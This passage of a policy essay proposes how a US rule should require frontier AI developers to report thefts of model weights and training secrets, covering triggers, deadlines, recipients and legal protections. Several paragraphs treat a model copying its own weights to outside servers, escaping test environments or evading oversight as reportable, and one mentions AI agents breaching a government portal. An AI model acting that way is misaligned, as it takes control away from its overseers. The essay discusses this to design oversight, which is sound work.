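A critic could say that reporting is pointless because rivals soon learn most methods without stealing them. There is good evidence that methods spread quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several laboratories followed within months of OpenAI releasing the first reasoning model. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and others work out what it did. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

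Rivals can also rediscover many methods with little computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models. Developers could still have produced half of them if limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the total computing power used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Toner told senators it would be a mistake to assume that Chinese advances rest solely on theft.

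These examples are biased toward methods that spread, because outsiders can study only the methods they know about. Barnett's 36 innovations all come from models whose developers published them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some training tricks leave no visible trace in the finished model, and that some secrets may stay valuable for years. Of the progress they could explain, Gundlach and colleagues attribute most to two major changes. If future progress is similarly concentrated, a few secrets may be worth far more than the typical one.

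Epoch AI doubts that a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could catch up by copying a method, partly because it would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. The theft of a method matters more when the recipient already has a large computing cluster and lacks only that method.

A lead of a few months may also be worth more than it used to be. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs may explain some of this speedup. If better methods explain much of the rest, each stolen method goes out of date sooner, but a rival that gets one early also makes more progress before then.

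Because secrets can lose their value quickly, the rule should let them expire, but this is only a weak reason to exclude them altogether. Information should stop counting once it is public, and register entries could lapse after a year unless the developer renews them. The rule should use a secret's value on the date of the theft. Otherwise, a company that discovered a theft a year later could argue that the secret was now worthless and there was nothing to report.

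### Publication and hiring

AI researchers still publish some of their work and talk to colleagues at other companies. If every accidental remark at a conference were reportable, employers might stop sending people to conferences. Limiting the rule to information obtained by improper means would remove most of this risk. The rule should also state that a developer's own decision to publish is never reportable. A register might still make companies somewhat more secretive, because research in the highest category is harder to clear for publication. This effect would probably be small compared with the commercial reasons they already have to keep valuable methods secret.

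Drafters need to take more care with hiring. The Ninth Circuit instruction distinguishes facts an employee has memorized from the employee's personal skills, but the two are hard to separate in someone who has spent five years training models. If a new job at a competitor could trigger a report to the government, researchers might be afraid to leave. Drafters can exclude general skill and experience, and specify that a change of employer is not by itself evidence of theft. The rule would still apply to an engineer who downloaded registered files before leaving.

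### Which developers and which models

The threshold of 10^26 training operations in the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act suits weights better than design secrets. If methods improve threefold a year, performance that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, so a company could have very advanced methods without reaching the threshold. The size of a single training run is also a poor measure of a company's research, since Epoch AI reports that AI laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments. A rule for design secrets could count all the computing power a company uses for AI research and training in a year.

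That change would bring in some smaller companies. In a study of seven American security compliance regimes, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms. Reporting a theft costs much less than meeting a security standard, but maintaining a register could be a real burden for a laboratory of 30 people. Small laboratories could be exempt from the register but still have to report a theft that clearly met the compute test. Suppliers that hold a frontier developer's secrets should at least have to tell the developer about a theft, as California already requires for personal data.

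Unreleased models should count. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a foreign government that waited for a public release before stealing a model would always be months behind, so internal models are the better target. Methods are also worth most before anyone has used them in a large training run. In the example above, the rival saved two-thirds of its run because it got the method before starting.

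A definition tied to an existing or released model would miss that theft. The statute could avoid this by covering design information "whether or not the developer has used it to train a model or has released any model that uses it". It should also cover copies of the weights that developers save partway through training. Companies would then sometimes report the theft of ideas that later failed. The compute test would exclude many of these cases, because a developer with no evidence that a method works would rarely have reasonable grounds to believe that it halves the cost of training.

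## Drafting a rule: which events count, how certain they must be and how fast to report

Once a rule defines the information it protects, it must specify which events involving that information trigger disclosure, how certain the company must be, and how soon it must report. The best trigger for early warning is probably unauthorized access, with a presumption that the intruder copied everything they could reach. If the rule instead required proof of copying or an injury, companies could stay silent about serious thefts. The company would send a short first notice within 72 hours and fuller reports later.

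### Which events should count

In the sample below, "covered information" means model weights and any design secrets that meet the combined definition above.

> "Reportable event" means an event in which a person or an AI model, without permission or beyond the permission given, (1) gained access to covered information, (2) copied it or moved it outside the developer's control, or (3) gained credentials or control of a system that would have allowed such access. The term includes the accidental release of files that contain covered information. It excludes answers that a public service gave to a customer.

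The rule should cover confirmed copying. It should also cover access without proof of copying, because a company often can't tell whether copying occurred. But some access is innocent, such as an employee opening the wrong folder. In the regulations under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions* excludes unintentional access by staff who act in good faith and within their authority, provided no improper use follows. The exclusion doesn't protect employees who snoop, and a rule for AI developers could copy it almost word for word.

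Attempted access should usually not count. Any large company receives a constant stream of phishing messages and failed logins, and an agency would learn almost nothing from a list of them. Item (3) covers only attempts that nearly succeeded.

The rule needs a separate sentence on accidental publication. If an engineer uploads training code to a public repository by mistake, nobody has broken in, and a stranger who downloads the code has arguably done nothing unauthorized, but the loss may be as bad as a theft. HIPAA's definition of a breach covers "disclosure" as well as access, with an exception if the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information, as when the post office returns a misaddressed letter unopened. The equivalent for a developer is a repository that was public for ten minutes while complete logs recorded no visitors. The sample wording refers to files so that the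 rule does not cover a careless remark at a conference.

An engineer who leaves with files usually had permission to read them, so a rule about "unauthorized access" might not apply. The words "beyond the permission given" and "outside the developer's control" are meant for this case, and they cover a download to a personal drive but not a method the engineer remembers. Mascellino reports that CISA already uses its revised incident form, released in November 2026, to ask whether an incident involved an insider threat.

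Large-scale distillation concerns developers, but a separate quarterly summary would suit it better than an incident report due within 72 hours. The distiller never enters the company's internal systems, and a user collecting training data can look much like a customer with a busy product. A campaign can also run for months, so a 72-hour deadline would make little sense. The summary could cover coordinated accounts, opened with false information, that collected more than a million answers to train another model. That threshold is illustrative, and would include the largest of the campaigns that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese firms, but not the smallest.

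Developers should have to file the same report when a model copies its own weights to an outside server as when a person steals them, because they lose control of the weights either way. Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives allow for this. The July FRONTIER Act doesn't specify who must exfiltrate the weights, and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act expressly covers a model that tries to exfiltrate weights on its own.

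Moran's bill doesn't make clear which incidents during tests developers must report. Its clause on models that evade oversight excludes some behavior that testers deliberately provoke. Its clause on weights instead uses the phrase "outside of a testing environment", which could describe either where the model acts or where it tries to send the weights. On the second reading, a developer that tested whether a model would try to copy its weights to an outside server might have to report every attempt. The rule should exclude such tests unless the model escapes the test environment.

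Under the sample rule, a model's escape from its testing environment would count only if the model reached covered information or came close to it. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* reads the FRONTIER Act as imposing a broader duty to report every escape. It adds that no networked environment is truly secure, and if that is right, escapes could be frequent. Laws about dangerous model behavior are a better place to cover escapes that don't meet the sample rule's test.

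### Near misses

Thefts of model weights will probably be rare, so near misses may be the main source of information about how thieves would attempt them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses as well as actual harms. It notes that the AI Incident Database, which held more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from deployed systems and so left out near misses.

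Moran's bill makes a near miss reportable only if the developer's own safeguards played no part in preventing the harm. This limits the number of reports, but the company must decide why an attack failed and has a reason to credit its safeguards. The rule also leaves out useful cases, such as an intruder who takes over an administrator's account and is stopped by an alarm one step before reaching the weights. Other developers would want to know how the intruder got that far and which alarm worked. The bill might cover that case as a credible attempted theft of weights, but not if the target was a training method.

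The sample rule instead depends on how far the intruder got, which investigators can usually establish more easily. Near misses can have a longer deadline, perhaps 30 days, unless the attacker used a flaw that probably exists at other developers.

### Suspicion, reasonable belief, discovery or determination

The defense contractors' clause sets the lowest standard of certainty because it applies when a compromise "may have" occurred. That standard is workable for systems that hold the government's own information. Applied to a frontier developer's whole research network, it would produce many reports of harmless events, such as an employee logging in while on holiday.

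Reasonable belief is a stricter standard, but it is still well short of proof. CISA does not define the term in its proposal, but it accepts that a company may need some preliminary analysis to rule out harmless causes, and it expects this to usually take hours, not days. Technical experts would normally form the belief, without waiting for executives. CISA rejected some commenters' request that the clock start only once a company had confirmed an incident. Its proposal also requires companies to begin the analysis as soon as reasonably practicable, so they cannot delay the deadline by declining to investigate.

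A rule that uses the word "discovery" should specify what the company must have discovered. In a single incident, a company might discover a suspicious login on Monday, a break-in on Wednesday and the loss of a training method two weeks later.

A formal determination is the easiest standard to verify afterwards, because meeting minutes will record it, but it is also the easiest to delay. F5 probably took about a month to make its determination.

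The FRONTIER Act has the best wording of the current proposals. Its reporting period starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Because the test is which facts the company knew, executives can't delay reporting by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. For design secrets, a reasonable belief that there was unauthorized access should be enough, because companies will often be unable to establish whether anyone copied anything.

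### A presumption of copying

A thief can photograph text on a screen or write it down, and the company's logs will show at most that someone opened the page. Often they will not show even that, because companies delete old logs to save money, some systems never record who read what, and a skilled intruder may erase the evidence.

Suppose an intruder copies the same research files from two developers. The first keeps detailed logs for a year, so it finds the download and can prove the theft. The second deletes its logs after two weeks and finds nothing. If the rule requires proof of copying, only the first has to report, which gives both developers a reason to keep fewer logs.

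Under an earlier interim rule, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) required notice of a health data breach only if there was a significant risk of harm to the patient. About 60 of the roughly 70 public comments on this approach supported it, but HHS changed it. In the Federal Register's *Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy, Security, Enforcement, and Breach Notification Rules* (2013), HHS said it thought the harm test was too subjective and that some people had taken the threshold to be much higher than it intended.

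Under the current rule, an improper use or disclosure of health information is presumed to be a breach unless the company demonstrates a low probability that the information was compromised. The company must consider at least four factors, and it must keep records that support its conclusion. A frontier AI rule could adapt all four:

| HIPAA factor | Version for covered information |
|---|---|
| The type and extent of the health information | How valuable the material within reach was, and how easily someone could copy it |
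| Who received or used it | Who got in, and whether they had a legal duty to protect the material |
| Whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it | What complete logs, stored where the intruder could not alter them, show |
| How far the company has reduced the risk | Whether the company has reliably recovered or destroyed every copy |

The rule should add that missing logs are not evidence that nobody copied anything.

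Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to get into a research system for nine days, and the company has logs for only the last two. Those logs show no downloads, but the company can't account for the other seven days. It must therefore report the incident and presume that the intruder copied every registered secret the account could read. If complete logs for all nine days showed that the intruder opened only a holiday calendar, the company could rebut the presumption and keep its analysis in case the agency asked for it.

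The same evidence can rebut the presumption for weights but not for documents. If a developer can prove from its network records that only three gigabytes left the company, the intruder cannot have taken a model whose weights fill several terabytes, but could still have taken the developer's most important research papers.

The presumption of copying will sometimes be wrong, and a company may reasonably dislike telling the government that its secrets were copied when they may not have been. The report should therefore distinguish presumed copying from proven copying, and the statute should apply the presumption only to the duty to report. If an ordinary employee's account could open half of the company's secrets, the report will look alarming, but this also gives the company a good reason to restrict the account's access.

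HHS decided against requiring notice of every improper disclosure. It gave the example of a fax sent to the wrong doctor, who called to say he had destroyed it. HHS expected that if companies didn't assess incidents first, they would send many notices about ones that had compromised nothing. The same reasoning supports a rebuttable presumption that developers must report access, rather than a duty to report all of it.

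### How fast to report

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that some frontier AI rules set a 72-hour reporting deadline and others set tiered deadlines. The table also includes the older rules.

| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California breach law | 30 calendar days, for notice to individuals | Discovery or notification of the breach |
| GDPR, Article 33 | 72 hours | Awareness of the breach |
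| SEC, Item 1.05 | 4 business days | The company's determination that the incident is material |
| CIRCIA (proposed rule) | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred; payment of the ransom |
| DFARS 252.204-7012 | 72 hours | Discovery of the incident |
| Cleared contractors, 32 CFR 117.8 | "Promptly" | Information about actual, probable or possible espionage |
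| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovery of a critical safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Determination or reasonable belief |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Reasonable belief |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Awareness of the breach |
| NIS2 | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification | Awareness of a significant incident |
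| FRONTIER Act (July bill) | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Knowledge or reasonable belief |

Seventy-two hours is becoming the usual reporting deadline. Rules for federal contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information will also use it, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* (Starks, 2026).

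The event that starts a reporting deadline often affects the due date more than the deadline's length does. Suppose an alarm flags an unusual login at 9 a.m. on March 1, and by 5 p.m. analysts have good evidence of a break-in. On March 12 they prove that data was copied, and on March 29 executives classify the incident as serious. A 72-hour deadline would fall on March 4 if it ran from the alarm or from the analysts' reasonable belief that a break-in had occurred, on March 15 if it ran from proof of copying, and on April 1 if it ran from the executives' decision. Allowing seven days would move each date by only four days.

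Three days is not enough to investigate a break-in, so the first notice should be short. It could state when the access began, whether it continues, how the intruder probably got in, what kind of covered information the intruder could reach, and whom to call. Under CISA's proposal, a company can generally answer "unknown at this time" in a first report if it does so in good faith and supplies the missing facts later. It can also tell CISA afterward that the incident turned out not to qualify.

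An early report can help other developers, who may be facing the same intruder that week. CISA wants reports early enough for companies to fix a weakness before attackers use it against them. It acknowledges that early conclusions are sometimes wrong and that reporting can interfere with the response to an incident, so it combines a fast first report with later updates.

A frontier AI rule could require a fuller report after 30 days and a final one when the company closes the investigation. If the intruder still has access, or used a flaw that other developers probably share, the company should send the first notice within 24 hours.

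### A year of incidents at one developer

The numbers in this example are illustrative assumptions, chosen to compare the triggers. A "serious theft" means that someone really did copy covered information.

| Incidents in one year | Number | Serious thefts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that the company blocked early | 2,000 | 0 |
| Alarms that looked like break-ins but were harmless | 60 | 0 |
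| Near misses | 5 | 0 |
| Access, with complete logs that show no copying | 12 | 0 |
| Access, with incomplete logs | 8 | 3 |
| Proven copying | 2 | 2 |

None of the five serious thefts injures anyone, and the company considers one of them material to its investors.

| Trigger | Reports | Serious thefts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Every attempt or alarm | 2,087 | 0 |
| Suspicion of access | 87 | 0 |
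| Reasonable belief that access occurred | 22 | 0 |
| Access, with a presumption of copying | 10 | 0 |
| Access, with a presumption of copying, plus near misses | 15 | 0 |
| Proven copying | 2 | 3 |
| Copying that the company considers material | 1 | 4 |
| Theft that causes death or injury | 0 | 5 |

Half of the ten reports filed under the presumption concern a serious theft, compared with about 6% of those filed under the suspicion standard. The company might also have to file a few more notices and later withdraw them. For example, it would file four of these notices if its log review took longer than 72 hours in four of the twelve cases without copying.

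Suppose the developer suffers the same intrusions, but its logs are incomplete in all 22 cases of access or copying. It would then file no reports under the proof standard, down from two, and all five thefts would go unreported. Under the presumption, its reports would rise from 10 to 22. The company could reduce that number by keeping better logs, which would also help its own investigators.

None of these triggers can catch a theft that the company never notices. The example also assumes that complete logs are reliable. If a skilled intruder could keep a theft out of them, the presumption would miss some thefts that a duty to report all access would catch.

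### The harm condition and early warning

An early warning needs to arrive before anyone is hurt, while a report meant to compensate victims or punish a careless company can come afterward. The warning should come while investigators can still trace the intruder and other developers can still change their passwords. If weights were stolen, it may also give the government months to prepare for misuse. In the earlier hospital attack example, the harm condition delayed the first report by seven months. If a training method is stolen, investigators may never trace the harm to the theft.

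There is a reasonable case for the condition. Security staff are busiest in the first days after a break-in, and filling out forms takes time away from removing the intruder. Most suspicious events turn out to be harmless, and officials who receive hundreds of false alarms may overlook a real incident. In the HIPAA debate, supporters of the harm test argued that companies know the facts best and that needless notices would make people anxious and then apathetic. AGA (2024), a gas industry association, made a similar argument when it joined three other energy groups in asking CISA to "continue to focus only on those incidents that would actually jeopardize operations".

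The argument about burden is much weaker against the ten to fifteen reports in the example than against a rule requiring companies to report every attempt, where it would be persuasive. If each first notice or near-miss report took 10 staff hours and the follow-up on each of the ten access cases took another 80, the developer would spend about 950 hours a year, or roughly half of one employee's time. Ten such developers would send about 150 reports a year, three a week, which a small team could read.

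CISA has considered the risk of too many reports on a far larger scale. When commenters warned about data overload, it replied that technology can help it manage large volumes and that it worries more about receiving too few reports. CISA has not yet had to test that forecast.

Other sectors offer some experience but little good data. HHS changed its test because of how people might interpret the wording, so its decision isn't evidence of how many breaches went unreported. The SEC counted very few filings about material incidents in 2022, but nobody outside the companies knows how many incidents they should have reported. The evidence is therefore better for showing that a subjective threshold causes inconsistent decisions than for estimating how many incidents go unreported because of it.

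HHS's experience is also evidence against a softer version of the condition, such as requiring a report only when there is a significant risk of harm. A developer would have to guess who has its training method and what they might do with it, usually within days and often without knowing who the intruder was. Its own staff can, however, investigate whether someone got in and what that person could reach.

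Even a few reports could distract the security team, which is a good reason to limit the first notice to one page and let the company answer follow-up questions after it has removed the intruder. But a developer that has time to brief its executives about a theft also has time to send that page.

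## Drafting a rule: who receives the report and how it may be used

The first report of a theft should go confidentially to one federal office, which would bring in the FBI and warn other developers. If the company proves that someone copied weights or important design secrets, it should also have to tell the public, but only once disclosure would no longer help the intruder. The law should restrict how regulators and litigants can use the confidential report, because a company that expects its report to be used against it in court will write as little as possible.

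### Possible recipients

| Recipient | What it could do with news of a theft | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Judge what the stolen material is worth to a rival or a foreign government | It also controls exports, so developers may fear new restrictions |
| CISA | Analyze the intruder's methods and warn other possible victims | Reports may go unread if it is short of staff |
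| FBI | Identify the thief, check for foreign ties and build a prosecution | Investigators may want secrecy for months, which delays warnings |
| Intelligence agencies | Find out whether a foreign laboratory has the material | Classification may stop them from telling the victim |
| State office | Enforce state law when federal agencies do nothing | It has little ability to trace a foreign intruder, and each state holds another copy of the report |
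| Other developers | Look for the same intruder and fix the same weakness | They may exploit the news or guess what the secret was |
| Investors | Reprice the shares and press for better security | Lawsuits may follow before anyone knows the facts |
| The public | Judge the company and its regulators | The thief learns what the company noticed |

According to Kolt and colleagues, a government recipient should be independent and able to secure, understand and act on the information. No American agency clearly has all of these qualities. The FRONTIER Act and Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act both name the Commerce Department as the recipient, and it employs people who understand AI models. But its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide in June 2026. A developer that had just lost a model's weights to a foreign government might reasonably fear similar treatment.

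CISA is probably the better first recipient. Large developers will probably have to report to it under CIRCIA anyway, and it has no comparable power over their models, though its parent department would gain such a power under the AI Kill Switch Act. CISA's weakness is staffing. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that around 1,000 of its workers have left. The 150 or so reports a year in the earlier example would add little to its workload, but CISA would need a dedicated AI team to keep them from getting lost among reports from hospitals and water systems. That team would send each report to the FBI the same day and ask Commerce to assess what the thief took.

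Naming a single office to receive reports matters more than which office is named. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency, and OpenAI learned of it in August. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to Australia's prime minister, the company gave notice only on September 10, by writing to a general government inbox. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) recommends designated contacts on both sides and a phone line staffed at all hours. Ortega's proposal concerns dangerous uses of released models, not theft, but the advice applies equally well here.

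Intelligence agencies would be most useful as a source of information for developers. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Mark Warner, would create a pilot program lasting at least three years. The National Security Agency would give developers that supply the federal government intelligence about foreign attempts to steal AI technology. The agency would have to write procedures for removing sensitive details so that the companies could use the intelligence.

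### For and against publicity

AI companies largely control what the public learns about their security failures. Senator Ed Markey, quoted by Johnson, complained that the public was learning critical details of recent AI-driven attacks "piecemeal" from companies with little incentive to disclose them. If companies had to report thefts publicly under their own names, customers and legislators could compare their security records. Executives might spend more on security to avoid embarrassment, although the evidence from breach-notification laws is too limited to show how much more. Public reports would also warn organizations outside a private network of developers, such as universities and data suppliers.

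The strongest arguments against publicity concern the days after a break-in. As critics of the SEC's rule point out, an announcement can alert the intruder and attract other attackers. Even a vague announcement can reveal part of a design secret. If a developer announces that someone stole its research on generating training data, competitors learn where to look for its recent progress.

The first two problems mostly disappear once the company has removed the intruder and fixed the vulnerability. The last one remains, so a public statement should identify the type of information taken but not its subject. Embarrassment alone is a poor reason for secrecy, because it is also what makes publicity effective.

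### A tiered design

The dates below are for a hypothetical developer that forms a reasonable belief on March 1, 2027 that someone has broken into its research systems, and files its first notice on March 4. The time periods are suggestions.

| Stage | Latest date | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential first notice to CISA | March 4 | Dates, likely method of entry, type of information within reach |
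| CISA's warning to other developers | March 5 | The intruder's methods, without the victim's name or the subject of the research |
| Fuller confidential report | April 3 | Cause, evidence of copying, repairs |
| Public statement by the developer | August 31 | That someone copied weights or design secrets, when, and whether the weakness is fixed |
| CISA's annual summary | The following year | Totals for all developers |

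CISA could postpone the August statement for 90 days at a time if the FBI were still pursuing the thief or if other companies had not fixed the same flaw. It should have to give Congress written reasons for each extension, because investigators will nearly always prefer more time. A publicly traded developer might have to disclose the theft to investors much earlier, unless the Attorney General delayed the filing.

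The warning to other developers needs the most careful editing. Kolt and colleagues propose that government, participating developers and independent experts receive complete reports of unauthorized access to weights or training infrastructure, but that only government receive details of training techniques. A report about stolen design secrets contains both kinds of information, so CISA should tell other developers how the intruder got in but not what the intruder took. Kolt and colleagues would also share information only with developers that contribute their own, which gives companies a reason to take part.

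The liability protections for this kind of sharing in the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act may lapse on December 11, 2026, when a stopgap measure expires, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. A frontier AI rule should include its own protection for companies that exchange warnings, so that that protection does not depend on repeated renewals.

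Annual totals would reveal trends but put little pressure on any one company. They might also fail to hide companies' identities, because there are so few frontier developers. As a partial solution, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing written narratives with broad categories, each containing enough reports to make identification harder. Suppose ten developers file 100 reports of access in a year, of which 40 involve stolen passwords and two involve a compromised data supplier. CISA could publish the total for stolen passwords and include the two supplier cases in a larger category.

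Warner's bill would go further and create a public database of AI incidents that omits the names of affected parties unless they agree to publication. But reporting would be voluntary, and the bill defines a security incident in terms of the operation of an AI system, so it may not cover a document copied from a staff forum.

### What aviation suggests about near misses

Aviation has long treated accidents and near misses differently. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its findings. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have also been able to report near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and people who file reports trust NASA partly because it cannot punish them. The FAA gives them limited immunity, which does not extend to accidents. *The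 California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the system as an example of using confidentiality to encourage reports.

The system has revealed many hidden hazards, though its effect on accident rates is hard to separate from that of better aircraft and training. It is voluntary, but European aviation offers evidence that a duty to report need not discourage candor. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes an EU regulation that combines mandatory reporting with the removal of identifying details and with "just culture", the principle that people should not suffer for honest mistakes.

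A frontier AI rule could copy this division. Developers would have to name themselves after a proven theft, but near misses and cases where the law only presumes copying would appear only in the totals. The comparison is imperfect because aviation's rules mainly protect individuals who might lose their licenses, while this one would protect companies worth billions of dollars. A company can more easily withstand the consequences of a report, so it has a weaker claim to immunity.

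### The protections in Moran's bill

The U.S. House text of Moran's bill contains most of the protections a drafter would need. It exempts reports from federal, state and local public-records laws. Submitting a report does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. Nobody may obtain the report, or material created solely to prepare it, in litigation or use either as evidence against the developer. Governments may not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

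Suppose Congress extended the bill to design secrets, and a developer reported that an intruder had copied a training method from its staff forum. In the report, the developer admitted that the forum did not require a second login step.

| Who wants to use the report | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A journalist who files a public-records request | The department refuses |
| A competitor that argues the method is no longer secret because the developer described it to the government | The argument fails |
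| A shareholder who sues over poor security | The shareholder cannot use the report, but can seek the forum's ordinary logs and settings |
| The SEC, which suspects that the developer should have filed an 8-K | It needs evidence from another source |
| A prosecutor who charges the thief | The prosecutor can use it, because the ban covers only cases against the developer |
| The Commerce Secretary, who wants to penalize a late report | The Secretary can use it to enforce the reporting duty |

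These protections resemble the ones CISA proposed under CIRCIA, but Moran's bill also lets any agency use the information to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national security or public safety. An agency could cite this broad exception to order the developer to add the second login step, and perhaps to impose new export restrictions on the developer's models, so the promise not to regulate is weaker than it looks. A better text would let agencies order specific repairs and write security rules for the whole industry, but not fine the developer for the failure it reported.

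The nuclear industry shows why regulators need some freedom to act on what they learn. Ortega notes that a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 led to new fire-safety rules in 1980, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed resident inspectors at every plant after the Three Mile Island accident. Ortega would let an agency investigate AI incidents and require every relevant developer to fix the weaknesses it found, which a complete ban on regulatory use of the reports would prevent.

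Moran's bill also lets Commerce share reports with other agencies but does not expressly let it warn other developers. The exception for preventing risks might cover such warnings, but a drafter should make this explicit.

### Whether the protections shield negligence

Critics can object that a careless developer could put the most damaging evidence out of reach by reporting a theft. The technology industry wants broad protections. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, asked Congress to keep material given to a federal review board out of lawsuits, regulatory proceedings and public-records requests, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

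Moran's bill partly answers the objection, because it preserves liability established from independent information. A developer could not protect its security logs by attaching them to a report. But this helps only a plaintiff who knows there is something to sue over. Under the bill, the public might never hear of the theft, so confidentiality could amount to immunity in practice.

The delayed public statement would fix most of this problem. Shareholders would learn that a theft had occurred and could demand the ordinary records, while the candid report stayed confidential. Congress should also withdraw the protections from a developer that knowingly files a false report or conceals a theft until someone else reveals it. Withdrawing them for negligence would be riskier, since almost any break-in can look negligent afterward and companies would go back to having lawyers write their reports.

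### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Confidential reports rarely produce a full public explanation of what went wrong. President Biden established the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to publish such explanations for major cyber incidents, as the NTSB does for plane crashes. Its three reports covered a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the Lapsus$ extortion group, and a break-in at Microsoft's cloud email service. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Federal Cyber Safety Review Board Sacked* (2025) describes the Microsoft report as "scathing", so the board could evidently criticize a powerful company.

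The Cyber Safety Review Board had a weak structure and lacked a secure legal footing. Tarah Wheeler, a security executive, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that all 15 members had other jobs, and that the board's first two reports offered simple recommendations that everyone could agree on. The board could not compel testimony, and some members worked for competitors of the companies it might investigate. The Department of Homeland Security drafted *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), but Congress had not passed such a law when the department dismissed every member in January 2025. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, according to TechTarget.

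A new board for AI would need full-time investigators, subpoena power and a statute that protects it from sudden dismissal. Markey's bill would provide much of this, with five Senate-confirmed members who serve five-year terms and do not assign legal fault. But the bill covers attacks by AI agents, so the board would have no clear power to investigate a person who stole a training method. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a separate proposal in November.

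Even a strong board would only make recommendations. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained at the 2024 hearing that many NTSB recommendations go unfulfilled. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that the law at least requires the FAA to consider them. Congress could require each developer to respond in writing to an AI board's recommendations.

### Penalties, investigations and whistleblowers

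Moran's bill sets a maximum fine of $2 million a day, so a developer that hid the March 2027 theft of its weights until October 1 could owe about $410 million, or 2.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that saw a 10% chance of getting caught might treat this as an expected cost of $41 million. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would increase that expected cost as much as making the fine five times larger.

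The U.S. House of Representatives text gives the Commerce Secretary substantial powers to find violations, including subpoenas, sworn testimony and inspection of company records. But the Secretary has to know where to look, and the developer's own security staff are the people most likely to know about a hidden theft. The bill does not protect them from dismissal. A frontier AI rule should protect any employee or contractor who reports a suspected theft to the agency or Congress in good faith, even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. It should also override confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, without permitting anyone to publish the secret itself.

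Kolt and colleagues suggest penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and independent auditors to help detect it. Penalties for negligence should apply only to the fuller report, because honest mistakes in a 72-hour notice are inevitable. Moran's bill already lists good-faith efforts to comply among the factors that set the size of a fine.

### Keeping the reports from becoming a target

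A government database of unfixed weaknesses at every leading developer would attract the same spies as the developers do, and government systems are not obviously safer than the developers' own. Nextgov/FCW reported in October 2026 that a hacktivist group had claimed responsibility for obtaining records from the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

Moran's bill would give Commerce 180 days to write procedures for protecting sensitive reports, but it would also require a "detailed description" of each incident. A safer rule would keep the detail at the company. The report would identify stolen research by its code name in the confidential register, and investigators would examine the documents on the developer's premises. CISA should store the register separately from the incident reports and delete technical details, such as passwords and network diagrams, once it no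 longer needs them.

### One theft, several reports

A single theft could trigger several reporting duties. Suppose a publicly traded developer with a defense contract and a security clearance has its training code stolen, along with restricted military data and the passport numbers of 600 Californian employees, and suspects a foreign government. Once CIRCIA's rule is in force, the developer might have to notify CISA, the Defense Department, the FBI, the SEC, the employees and California's attorney general. A separate frontier AI rule would add a seventh report.

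Other industries already face overlapping cybersecurity rules. In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies, according to Ampyx Cyber. Electric utilities offer a small precedent for a remedy, because they can use an Energy Department form to file a report that their industry's reliability standards require.

A frontier AI rule could let a developer meet its reporting duties to CISA, the Defense Department and the FBI with one form, which CISA would forward immediately. Congress should write this into the statute, because CIRCIA's exception for duplicate reports depends on formal agreements between agencies. The notices to employees and the SEC filing should stay separate, since employees need to know if their passport numbers were stolen, while investors need to know how the incident affects the business.

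Combining the forms creates a legal risk because the Defense Department can use a contractor's report for any lawful government purpose. If the weakest protections applied to the shared form, developers would have good reason to keep filing separately. The statute should apply the frontier rule's protections to the form whichever agency receives it, as Moran's bill does when Commerce shares a report with another agency.

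## Testing the thresholds on known incidents

The sample rule below combines the drafting choices from the last three sections. Its numbers are illustrative.

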